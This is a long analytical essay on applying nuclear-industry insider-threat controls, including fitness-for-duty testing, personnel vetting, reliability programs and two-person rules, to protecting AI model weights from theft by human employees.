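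New York's argument has merit. The gap between employees and contractors does not show that a 25 percent testing rate is enough for employees, and the NRC's figures show their violation rate rising. Their low rate may also be partly due to testing at 50 percent. But few violations would probably be missed as a direct result of the change, since 12,600 tests would find about 35 at the 2021 rate. The larger risk is that more employees might use drugs if they expected fewer tests, and the yearly figures cannot show how many would.

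The proposal would also make testing harder to evade by letting operators use saliva instead of urine for any drug test, with a collector watching the person give the sample. At present they may use saliva only when direct observation is already required, such as when they suspect cheating. With nearly 300 known attempts to cheat each year, wide use of saliva tests might catch more people than the lower random rate would miss, but operators could keep using urine.

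The NRC would also require refresher training every two years instead of every year, and would no longer require operators to audit laboratories and submit fatigue reports each year. If a storm or an epidemic forced staff to stay on site, operators could replace the normal limits on working hours with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Would testing protect model weights?

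The main safety reason for fitness-for-duty programs does not apply to guarding model weights. In an emergency, a reactor operator may have only minutes to act, and a mistake can contribute to a release of radiation. An engineer who mishandles a weight file does not cause a physical accident within minutes. The harm depends on whether someone gets a copy and what they do with it, and the company can build delays and reviews into most actions involving the file.

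The NRC ties fitness rules partly to the consequences of a mistake. In May 2026 it proposed separate rules for very small reactors. According to Pillsbury, an operator could design its own fitness program if, for example, no credible staff error could cause a radiation dose above 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background exposure. The operator would still have to show the NRC that its program worked.

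Impairment could still lead to mistakes that expose weights. A drunk engineer might open a storage folder to the whole company, or approve a request without reading it. But the nuclear figures give little reason to think that drug tests would prevent many such errors. In 2021, operators tested 360 people after events and found three violations, a rate of 0.83%, which is close to the rate for all tests. They found none in 75 tests of their own employees. These workers already faced random testing, so the figures don't show what would happen without it. They do suggest that most serious errors in a tested workforce have other causes. Requiring a second person to approve changes to storage permissions would also catch sober engineers' mistakes, including those caused by tiredness or carelessness.

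The argument about pressure has more to do with theft. A person with a hidden addiction may need money or fear exposure, and a recruiter could exploit either. Part 26 warns that an "undetected or untreated substance abuse problem" could expose the program's staff to attempts to influence them. The argument is plausible, but the yearly statistics count failed tests, not recruitment attempts, so they can't show how often recruiters exploit addiction. The engineers in the public AI cases seem to have had other motives. Linwei Ding and, by xAI's account, Xuechen Li took files while planning to work elsewhere.

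Drug tests also miss much of what makes people vulnerable, such as debt or a gambling habit. Many of the people they do catch would pose little risk to the weights. Marijuana accounted for 43% of the substances found among nuclear employees in 2021, and adults may legally use it in California, where several leading AI developers are based. If a developer gave 1,000 people raw weight access and tested them at the nuclear rate, it would run 500 random tests a year. It would find one or two violations if its staff resembled nuclear employees.

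Harsh penalties could make workers easier to blackmail, since someone who expects to be fired for a drug problem has a stronger reason to hide it. The confidential counseling in Part 26 and the chance to return after a first positive test probably reduce that risk. An AI developer could offer confidential help with addiction and debt without testing anyone, which seems a better first step than random urine tests.

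Fatigue is a more practical concern if engineers at AI companies work the long hours the industry is known for. Exhausted people misread alerts and approve things they should question. But nuclear practice is not a precedent for capping the hours of everyone with access to weights. The NRC limits hours only in certain jobs, and it exempts companies holding bomb-usable material, where theft is a central worry. The nearest equivalents to those jobs at an AI developer would be the administrators who can change permissions on weight storage, the people who approve requests to copy weights, and the security staff who would have to stop a theft in progress.

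Under the nuclear rules, anyone called in for an unscheduled shift must say whether they feel fit for work and whether they have drunk alcohol in the past five hours. If they have been drinking, the operator must check their fitness but may not punish them for it. An AI developer could usefully ask the same questions of an administrator woken at two in the morning to repair the system that stores the weights, and give the job to a colleague if the administrator doesn't feel fit.

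## How well do vetting and observation identify insiders?

Unlike cocaine use, a worker's intention to steal cannot be confirmed by any test. Background checks, interviews and colleagues' observations rely on signs such as debt or resentment, which many honest people also show. Because thieves are rare, even good screening flags far more honest people than thieves.

### The arithmetic of rare events

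Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom will one day try to steal its weights. Its screening process flags 80% of future thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 1.6 thieves and about 100 innocent people, so a flagged employee would have less than a 2% chance of being a thief. Half of the flagged employees would be thieves only if the process wrongly flagged about one innocent person in 1,250.

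The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The council, which advises the US government on science, imagined a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies and assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. Examiners can set the test to fail more people or fewer, and the table shows both settings beside the AI developer's screen.

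| Screen | Staff | Insiders | Insiders flagged | Honest people flagged | Honest people flagged per insider caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 2,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 100 | 62 |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 20 |

On the strict setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. On the sensitive setting, it flags eight of the spies, but investigators then have to find them among the 1,606 people who failed.

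Real polygraph screening would probably do worse. The National Research Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which used questions about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the Energy Department to rely on in screening its staff, and that a failed test should at most trigger an investigation. Congress told the department to rework its polygraph program with the council's findings in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options that ranged from expanding the program to ending it.

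The NRC's access rule for nuclear plants does not require a polygraph test, but the same arithmetic applies to any screening method. Doctors sometimes follow a weak screening test with a better one. If the AI developer gave its flagged employees a second, equally accurate check, about five innocent people and one thief would remain flagged. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. An honest engineer with large debts and relatives abroad may look risky in both, and a thief with a clean record may pass both.

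Psychological tests have a similar weakness. The US Defense Department asked researchers whether it should extend them to most or all of its applicants. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) found solid evidence that some traits, such as narcissism, are related to insider attacks. But much of that evidence comes from assessing attackers afterward, and most people with these traits never attack. They also cite an estimate that 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers. They advised the department to start with people in the riskiest jobs, and to reassess employees when colleagues raise concerns, because a person's risk changes over time.

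Cutting the number of people with access can achieve more than screening them, and it doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. If the AI developer reduced raw weight access from 2,000 people to 200, and future thieves were spread evenly through the staff, the expected number of thieves with access would fall from 2 to 0.2. The 80% screen would leave 0.4 among the original 2,000, even if the developer removed everyone it flagged. Screening the smaller group would also produce about 10 false alarms instead of 100. The real gain could be smaller, because someone who already plans a theft may seek out a job with access.

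### Insiders who passed the checks

Nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents but have no comparable system for security incidents, so few cases are public. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) therefore drew on cases from banks, armies and spy agencies as well as nuclear plants. They chose cases that involved mistakes, so their sample illustrates how vetting fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

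In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, insiders either took the material or helped the thieves. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted longtime employee of the Luch nuclear facility in Podolsk, Russia, stole 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from the facility.

Other insiders have damaged plants. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, working with the African National Congress, set off explosives on the steel lid of a reactor vessel at Koeberg in South Africa, before the plant began operating. In 2012 engine coolant turned up in the oil of a backup diesel generator at the San Onofre plant in California, and an internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering. The generator would have failed if the plant had needed it. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, shutting the reactor down for more than four months.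 Suspicion fell on people with access to the plant.

None of these incidents released radiation, but they are not isolated. An NRC study counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 US reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of the acts to insiders.

Honest employees can also become insiders under pressure. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland after taking two managers' families hostage and forcing the managers to help. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. If the managers were honest, no background check could have identified them as a risk.

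Some insiders use their knowledge of the security system to avoid detection. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. He also avoided posts that would have required a polygraph. Bunn and Sagan conclude that the people who know most about an organization's defenses need especially close monitoring. At an AI developer, these would include administrators who can read or turn off security logs, and staff who investigate colleagues.

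GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reports in *DOD Personnel* (2000) that 80 people were convicted of spying against the United States between 1982 and 1999. Of these, 68 worked for the Defense Department, and all had passed security investigations and held clearances. Vetting therefore misses some spies, but the figures reveal little about how many it keeps out. People without clearances rarely have secrets to sell, so most convicted spies would hold clearances even if vetting worked well.

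Loyalty checks also do little about carelessness. John Deutch, a director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet.

### Two reliability programs

The US military uses its Personnel Reliability Program to vet people who work with nuclear weapons. A commander certifies each person after a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. Colleagues and supervisors then watch for problems, and the commander can withdraw the certification.

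Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives removal rates for 1975 to 1990. In 1975 the military removed 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9% by 1990, when 1,900 of 66,510 people lost their certification. Abrams attributes most of the decline to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy introduced in 1981. Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals and alcohol for 11%. Most of the other removals were for unstable behavior, criminal convictions, courts-martial or poor attitude.

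At the 1990 rate, an AI developer with 2,000 people in such a program would remove nearly 60 of them a year. The military's figures don't show how many of the people removed would have done harm. Abrams treats the 1,900 removals in 1990 as evidence that at least that many unstable people were in the force at any one time. But a commander could remove someone for a poor attitude, which doesn't make that person dangerous, and the count leaves out dangerous people whom nobody noticed.

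Some of those people were discovered at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. Over about a year beginning in January 1989, four certified men connected with the base killed themselves or others. None of them misused a nuclear weapon, but recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them. One, a technician named Shyam Drizpaul, shot two crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself. The navy later found that people had known he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

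By the 2010s, critics mainly complained that the program was too cautious about the wrong things. In April 2013 a Pentagon advisory task force called it "mired in bureaucratic excesses", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line*. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) called the program as practiced "enormously wasteful, harmful" and said it did not help commanders judge whether people were reliable.

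The reviewers found that units had come to use the program to protect themselves from inspectors, who searched years of medical records for mistakes. Units suspended people for a sprained ankle, or for an eye appointment because the doctor might dilate their pupils. One medical office reread the complete records of every new arrival, which could keep a person from working for six to eight weeks. Yet commanders had told an earlier task force that they worried far more about stress from work, family and money than about medication.

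These practices also changed how people behaved. Some conscientious staff skipped medical treatment to avoid letting down their teams. Others claimed to be stressed to escape unpleasant duties, a tactic they called "playing the card". An AI developer could create similar incentives if engineers lost access whenever they sought counseling, or if auditors judged its vetting by how complete its files were.

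The military changed the program after the review. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that the Defense Department dropped a rule requiring commanders to immediately suspend people over any information that appeared disqualifying. Inspectors began to rely more on interviews and scenarios than on files. The Air Force moved its guards into a separate program that decides who may carry a weapon. At the end of 2016, the two programs together covered 47,067 people.

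During that move, the Air Force reconsidered 3,167 guards it had earlier removed or disqualified, and 2,628 of them (83%) regained their eligibility. Some had since recovered from medical problems, so not all of these cases were false alarms. But the figure suggests that many exclusions outlasted the reasons for them. When GAO asked, the Air Force had not yet assessed how well the new arrangement worked.

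The Department of Energy set up its Human Reliability Program in 2004 by merging a program for positions critical to national security with one for people who worked directly with nuclear explosives. The merged program relies heavily on medical and psychological assessment. According to Baweja and colleagues, applicants at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee have an interview, take cognitive tests and answer questionnaires about mental illness. Employees then have a psychological examination every year, while people in critical jobs at commercial nuclear plants have one every five years.

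Removal rates for the Energy Department's program are harder to find than the military's, and they would be just as difficult to interpret. A high rate might mean managers were strict or many staff were unreliable.

### What colleagues notice, and what they report

Behavioral observation can detect changes that a check at hiring cannot, but only if colleagues report what they see. Reporting failed in the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, but not to vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules already required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, though there is no sign that he damaged a plant.

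Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97% of the cases, supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior before the attack, and the organization had ignored it. The study looked only at people who went on to attack, so this figure doesn't show that most attacks are preventable. If 10% of honest employees behave similarly, the AI developer with 2,000 staff would have about 200 people to look into, and at most two of them would be thieves.

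In the same study, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Employers may find this more useful because they know when they have demoted someone and can review that person's access the same day, without relying on a colleague's report.

People who notice warning signs keep quiet for ordinary reasons. Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing him would have been slow, the army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base. Some fellow officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his views would look discriminatory. An AI developer might also be reluctant to lose a scarce researcher, and a manager might prefer to let a difficult employee move to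 another team.

Bunn and Sagan cite research by Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, as evidence that people systematically underreport the signs of insider problems. The Defense Department's personnel security research center later tried to measure how much never reaches the security system at all. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, took serious events that other government databases had already recorded and looked for a matching entry in the system that tracks security clearances. Because the result depended on how long they allowed for an entry to appear, they gave ranges:

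| Event | Share with no matching security report |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigations | 66–73% |
| Sexual assault reports | 82–92% |
| Arrests | 86–93% |
| Positive military drug tests | 91–98% |

These figures show that officials often failed to pass on events that another part of the government had already documented. They do not measure how often coworkers stay silent. The researchers may also have missed some reports that were filed late or under an unexpected category. Even so, if officials seldom pass on a failed drug test, they seem unlikely to do better with a vague worry about a colleague's mood.

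Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended sending such records to the security system automatically. An AI developer could do this with information it already holds, such as resignations, disciplinary findings and unusual downloads, and rely on colleagues to report only what its records don't show. For those reports, experts consulted in a study by PERSEREC (2019), the same research center, suggested training people with realistic scenarios and holding them accountable for reporting.

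### Deterrence and uncounted thefts

Vetting's largest benefit may be deterrence, which case histories leave out because no one can count the people deterred. Someone who plans to steal may not apply for a job that involves an investigation, and an employee who expects colleagues to notice may decide against stealing. The National Research Council thought that even the polygraph probably had some value in deterring violations and prompting admissions, because people believed in the test, whether or not it was accurate. The Justice Department's review of the Hanssen case listed his conviction that he could "get away with it" among his reasons for spying, which suggests that visible monitoring might discourage some insiders. Vetting can also discourage honest people, and the council warned that security organizations could lose skilled staff who feared a false polygraph result.

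Continuing observation has a stronger record than the cases alone suggest. Between 1975 and 1990, the military removed about 66,000 people from its reliability program after they had passed the initial screening. Most were probably not future thieves or saboteurs. The program could still have been worth its cost if a few of them would have caused a disaster, but statistics would not show this.

The small number of known thefts is weaker evidence for nuclear vetting than it seems, partly because thefts would be rare even without vetting. Suppose a group of plants would average two insider thefts a decade without vetting and one with it. The chance of a decade with no thefts would be about 14% without vetting and 37% with it, so such a decade would be less than three times as likely with vetting as without. If thefts were ten times rarer, the chances would be about 82% and 90%, and a decade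 with no thefts would be almost no evidence that vetting works.

The count also leaves out undiscovered thefts. Bunn and Sagan report that in the nuclear thefts whose circumstances remain unclear, nobody had noticed that the material was missing. Copied weights would be even easier to overlook. Nuclear sites also have guards, locks, radiation detectors and inventories as well as vetting, so a low number of thefts does not show which of these protections prevented others.

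Operators could learn more by testing their programs. For example, a company could have a trusted employee ask colleagues for access he does not need and see whether anyone reports him. Bunn and Sagan recommend realistic tests but acknowledge they are hard to run, because staff who know about a test behave differently. The guard contractor at Y-12 earned $2.2 million in bonuses for performance in security exercises that included mock attacks. Investigators found in 2004 that its managers had been telling the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

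## How does a two-person rule work, and how does it fail?

Under a two-person rule, nobody may carry out a given task, or be near a given asset, without a second authorized person who can spot a wrong act. A would-be thief then needs an accomplice or a colleague who isn't paying attention. The rule can work without anyone knowing who the thief is, whereas vetting requires picking out a few future thieves from a large honest workforce and often fails.

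### What the rule requires

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes security guidance for nuclear operators worldwide. When operators use the two-person rule to monitor nuclear material, the agency recommends that both people be authorized and know the work. Each should have an unobstructed view of the other and of the material, enough training to recognize an unauthorized act, and a way to report it in time for guards to stop a theft.

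US rules for weapons-usable material require at least two people for certain jobs. The rules in force in July 2026 are in eCFR's *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures*, and the security package that the NRC proposed that June is not yet final. Any access to a room where a company stores or processes plutonium or highly enriched uranium must involve at least two people. Two people must pack material for shipment, witness the weighing and check the seals. Two trained people must make any repairs to security equipment, and the security force must test it afterward.

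Other pairs check what leaves the room. Two people scan and seal each drum of contaminated waste, and a team of at least two searches everything else that goes out, including the trash. The searchers cannot have access to the room, so a worker who hid plutonium in a trash bag would need help from outside the group he works with.

NIST's *two-person control* reproduces the Defense Department's definition, which requires at least two authorized people to keep the material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must know the security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect procedure. DOE's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* states only the aim that no one has unrestricted access to nuclear explosives while alone.

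Two-person integrity, the version for secret cryptographic keys, depends more on locks. According to the training text *Two-Person Integrity*, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The storage container has two combination locks, and nobody may hold both combinations. The equipment that uses the keys also has two locks.

Together, these rules require that both people are authorized, that both can recognize a wrong act, and that neither can finish the task alone. Locks can enforce the last condition, but recognizing a wrong act takes knowledge. A guard watching an engineer type could not tell a routine backup of the weights from a theft, so the engineer would in practice be working alone.

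The rule works better against some insiders than others. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to stop when someone challenges him, but a violent one may attack his partner instead. An insider who only passes information to outsiders may never do anything that a partner could see. The rule also gives honest employees some protection from coercion, because a criminal who threatens one engineer's family still needs a second engineer to cooperate. A well-organized gang can threaten two families, as the Northern Bank robbers did.

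### Which jobs let one person do harm?

A company can't pair people up until it knows which jobs are risky to leave to one person. Another NRC rule, 10 CFR 11.11, requires companies that hold enough nuclear material for a bomb to identify those jobs. The version on FindLaw, current as of January 2025, covers every job in which one person could steal material or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation.

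The rule covers jobs whose holder could succeed alone, with help from someone who lacks the higher of two NRC clearances, or by ordering or forcing anyone else to help. It therefore covers managers who can direct routine movements of plutonium, even if they never touch it. It also covers the entire security force and anyone who can change security procedures or work unescorted in an alarm station.

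People in these jobs generally need the higher clearance, and others who enter the protected area unescorted need at least the lower one. According to a footnote, the clearances do not replace the duty to observe people near the material, so the NRC uses both vetting and observation.

An AI developer could apply the same test to its weights, and it would find people missing from a list of everyone with raw weight access. A head of infrastructure, for example, might not have permission to read the weight file but could tell a junior engineer to copy it. If the engineer does whatever the boss says, only the boss is deciding whether to copy the weights, even though two people are involved.

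### The Walker spy ring

Cryptographic keys are a closer comparison to model weights than plutonium is, because a key is information and a thief can copy it. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He photographed the printed key lists and put them back, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. After he left the navy, his friend Jerry Whitworth, another navy communications specialist, supplied more keys. The FBI arrested Walker in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

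The US military tightened two-person handling of keys after the arrests. A spy has trouble photographing a key list if a colleague must be present whenever the container is open. This guards against copying as it happens, which matters most when the owner can't detect the loss afterward.

The ring also shows how the rule can fail. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and two locks would not have stopped two members of the ring who shared a shift. The comparison with weights is imperfect because a thief needs to copy a weight file only once. The military changes its cryptographic keys often, so the Soviets needed a steady supply of new copies, and each delivery was another chance to catch someone.

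### How much does a second person add?

Suppose each of two people is corrupt with probability p, and the rule fails only if both are. If the two are independent, the rule fails with probability p². With p = 0.001, adding the second person reduces the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million.

But colleagues are rarely independent. They may share a grievance or a friend, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one may ask for an introduction to the other. If r is the correlation between one person's being corrupt and the other's, the probability that both are corrupt is:

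p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this comes to 0.000001 + 0.0000999, or about one in 9,900. The second person now improves protection only about tenfold.

| Correlation (r) | Chance that both are corrupt | Improvement over one person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

Nobody has a good estimate of r for insiders, so the table can't predict how often a real pair would fail, but it does show which measures would help most. If one person is corrupt, the partner is also corrupt with probability p + r(1 − p), which is close to r when p is small. Better vetting that cut p tenfold would make the pair fail about a tenth as often, but adding the second person would still reduce failures by a factor of about 10. To increase that reduction, an employer has to pair people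 who have little in common, for instance by choosing an approver from another team with a different manager. The NRC's requirement that searchers come from outside the room they check probably has this effect.

The calculation also assumes that the insider can't choose the partner. Suppose an engineer needs one approval and may ask any of 200 people, each corruptible with probability 0.001. Even if the approvers are independent, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With only ten possible approvers, it would be about 1%.

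An insider would have to find the willing approver. If he asked approvers at random, and each honest one reported him 10% of the time, he would have about a 1% chance of finding help before somebody turned him in. The 18% figure is therefore an upper limit, which applies to someone who already knows whom to ask. Friends often know whether the other would be willing. The two bodyguards who killed Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 had arranged to be on duty together.

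Assigning the approver at random brings the chance back to one in a thousand for each request. This works only if the engineer can't withdraw a request and resubmit it until they get the approver they want. A company would need to keep the same approver on a resubmitted request, or at least investigate repeated withdrawals.

Shrinking the pool means that the same few people approve one another's work every week. The IAEA warns that long friendship can make a pair complacent and advises managers to rotate partners whenever possible. NIST's guidance on computer systems, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, also suggests rotation to reduce collusion. A developer with ten approvers can rotate them, but they will soon all know each other. A pool of a few dozen, drawn from different teams and assigned by software, might be a reasonable compromise.

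### Honest people who let it through

A thief can get past a two-person rule without a corrupt partner if an honest approver doesn't check requests carefully. If an honest approver would miss 5% of malicious requests, the second person improves protection by at most a factor of 20. A correlation of 0.1 as well would lower that to about 7. Approvers at a busy company might easily miss more than 5%, since nearly every request they see is legitimate.

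Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, described three ways that adding guards at nuclear plants after September 11 could make the plants less secure. In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several protections at once, and an added guard can himself be an insider threat. In social shirking, each guard relies on the others to stay alert. In overcompensation, managers who feel safer take risks they would otherwise avoid.

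Shirking and overcompensation can both occur with approvals. An engineer may shirk by checking a command less carefully because someone else will review it, while the reviewer assumes the engineer has checked it. A company might overcompensate by giving more people access to its weights, reasoning that nobody can use that access alone.

How far Sagan's concern about adding insiders applies here depends on what the added people can do. Unlike a guard with a gun and a key, someone who can only approve requests can't do harm alone. But a developer that needs pairs on every shift has to authorize more people, and if they can also submit requests, more people might start a theft.

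Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three effects on a computer. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive. Shirking made those errors worse and also wasted effort, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. The simulation relies on assumptions about how guards behave, so it tests Sagan's logic more than it tests real plants. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that his arguments show only that plants must think carefully about the number of guards, not that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit.

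Hospitals have better data on how well a second person checks, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave nurses simulated cases that contained deliberate errors. Only 9% of nurses working alone noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% of pairs. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. The trial was small, but the second check seems to have helped, even though two thirds of the pairs missed the dosage error.

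The second nurse often doesn't check independently. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in Australia give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The nurses usually did one, but it was independent in only 36 cases, or 1%. Much more often, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had calculated. When nurses double-checked this way, errors were about as common as with one nurse. When they chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, errors were less common, perhaps because they were paying more attention.

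These studies concern honest mistakes. An insider would try to make a malicious request look routine, so approvers would probably do worse against theft than nurses do against errors. The Australian results still suggest that approvers might do better if they worked out what a command would do before reading the engineer's explanation of why it is needed.

Deference to senior people is another problem. In an experiment that Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, a stranger who said he was a doctor telephoned 22 nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to do it when an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar test with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 complied.

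Both experiments were small, and medicine has changed since then. But the difference between them fits the IAEA's insistence that both people understand the work. An AI developer could apply this by never letting managers submit requests to their own staff for approval, and by giving every approver someone outside the requester's chain of command to consult.

### The Minot incident

In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed. The bomber sat outside overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. About 36 hours passed before anyone realized the warheads were missing from storage.

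The people who removed the missiles from storage, those who towed them to the aircraft and the bomber's own crew should all have caught the mistake in their checks. Each group skipped or shortened those checks, apparently assuming that somebody earlier had made sure. One member of the bomber's crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were unarmed.

Nobody at Minot was trying to steal anything, and the airmen weren't working alone. The special precautions for nuclear weapons, including the two-person rule, depend on people knowing that a weapon is nuclear, and everyone involved believed that the weapons they were handling were not. A company could make a similar mistake if someone copied model weights into a folder labeled as test data. Its two-person rule might then protect the original but leave the copy open to anyone with access to the folder. Software that identified weight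 files by their contents instead of their labels would help.

Urgent work creates another gap. The NIST guidance tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response, so most companies would want to let one person act alone in an emergency. But the IAEA warns that an insider might fake an emergency or cause a real one to hide a malicious act. Fixing an outage doesn't require copying weights outside the company, so an AI developer could let a lone administrator restart a system at night but not export files from it.

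### The NSA after Snowden

The best-documented attempt to apply a two-person rule to computer administrators was at the NSA. The Department of Defense Inspector General, which reported on the agency's response to the Snowden leak in August 2016, says Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the agency began 40 security measures, called Secure the Net. One was to require two people for access to its data centers and machine rooms. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency also began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data.

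The NSA's director wanted all 40 measures finished by June 2015. That month, the agency told Congress that 34 were complete. The auditors examined seven measures they considered especially important and visited four sites between January and July 2016. Their report is heavily redacted, but the main findings are readable.

The NSA had carried out two of the seven measures effectively. It had designed a new system with several levels of administrator access and reviewed who its administrators were. According to the summary of the report in FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), the agency also reduced the number of administrators. Two more measures, including the two-person rule for data centers, were only partly in place.

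Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter the data centers. But at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, the auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment. The agency had no guidance on managing keys, and it did not supervise people closely enough once they were inside. Two people might therefore enter a room together, as the rule required, and then work on different machines out of each other's sight. To prevent this, the IAEA makes it a condition that each person can see both the other and the material.

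The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people it needed to monitor. Before the leak, it did not know how many people had privileged access, meaning more power over a system than ordinary work requires. It reported a figure to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from a spreadsheet it later could not produce. It then withdrew this access from some users and made them reapply, but the total rose steadily once re-enrollment began. The number of people allowed to move data on removable media, such as USB drives, also rose.

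The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. The NSA had not decided in advance how it would measure completion, and it reported some partly finished measures as complete. A senior NSA technology official repeatedly told them that the agency was more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks first. In its reply, the NSA said it had moved quickly because the danger was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". It also argued that no single measure could remove the threat. The auditors agreed, but maintained that the agency could have done more.

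Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general had again found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) listed the same finding as a significant unresolved problem, almost nine years after the leak. Neither account gives the number of sites that fell short or connects the weakness to a theft. The NSA had more money, legal authority and reason to act than almost any company, yet it struggled to make sure that two people entered a room together and watched each other.

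Securing the rooms would also have covered only part of what administrators can do. The IAEA cautions that an insider with privileged access may be able to compromise several physically separate systems remotely and at the same time. An administrator who can copy weights from a laptop at home doesn't need to enter the room, so the software that carries out the command has to enforce the two-person rule.

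## How can two people control a file that can be copied?

Nuclear two-person rules are designed for material that a thief must carry out of a building, and whose loss may show up when someone next weighs the stock. But an administrator in another country can copy a weight file in a few hours, and the original stays in place.

Weights are also in constant use, unlike plutonium, which can sit in a vault between jobs. The weights of a popular model are in the memory of many servers at once. RAND counts five settings in which a developer has to protect them, including training, research and servers that another organization runs. A company couldn't station two people beside every copy, so it has to let machines use the weights unattended and require a second person for the actions that could release them.

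### Plutonium, secret keys or security plans?

Plutonium and model weights are both valuable to thieves because they are hard to make and useful as soon as someone has them. But guards protect plutonium by controlling a physical object, and most of their methods don't work for a file.

Secret cryptographic keys resemble model weights more closely than nuclear weapons do, since a spy can copy them unnoticed, as John Walker did in the US Navy. A cipher machine can also use a key without the operator reading it, just as a server can run a model for someone who never sees the weights. However, a navy that discovers a theft can protect later messages by changing its keys, while a developer cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights.

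Nuclear plants must also protect their security plans, which, unlike model weights, people need to read to do their jobs. The NRC designates these plans as Safeguards Information, which is sensitive but not legally classified. Under the current rule, a company may store them only on stand-alone computers that are not connected to a network unauthorized people can use.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed a security package, not yet final, that would add another option. The plans would stay on a server inside a locked security container, and authorized people could view them over a network through a virtual desktop or a thin client (a terminal that shows another computer's screen but keeps no copy). The system would have to prevent anyone from moving the plans to an unapproved computer, deliberately or by accident. The NRC argues that stand-alone computers are a heavy burden, especially for companies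 designing new reactors, and that cybersecurity has matured since it wrote the rule.

This arrangement would suit weights even better than it suits security plans. Someone viewing a plan can photograph the screen, and a few dozen photographs might be enough to copy it. RAND estimates that a person can read about 100 bits per second, and at that rate reading one terabyte would take about 2,500 years.

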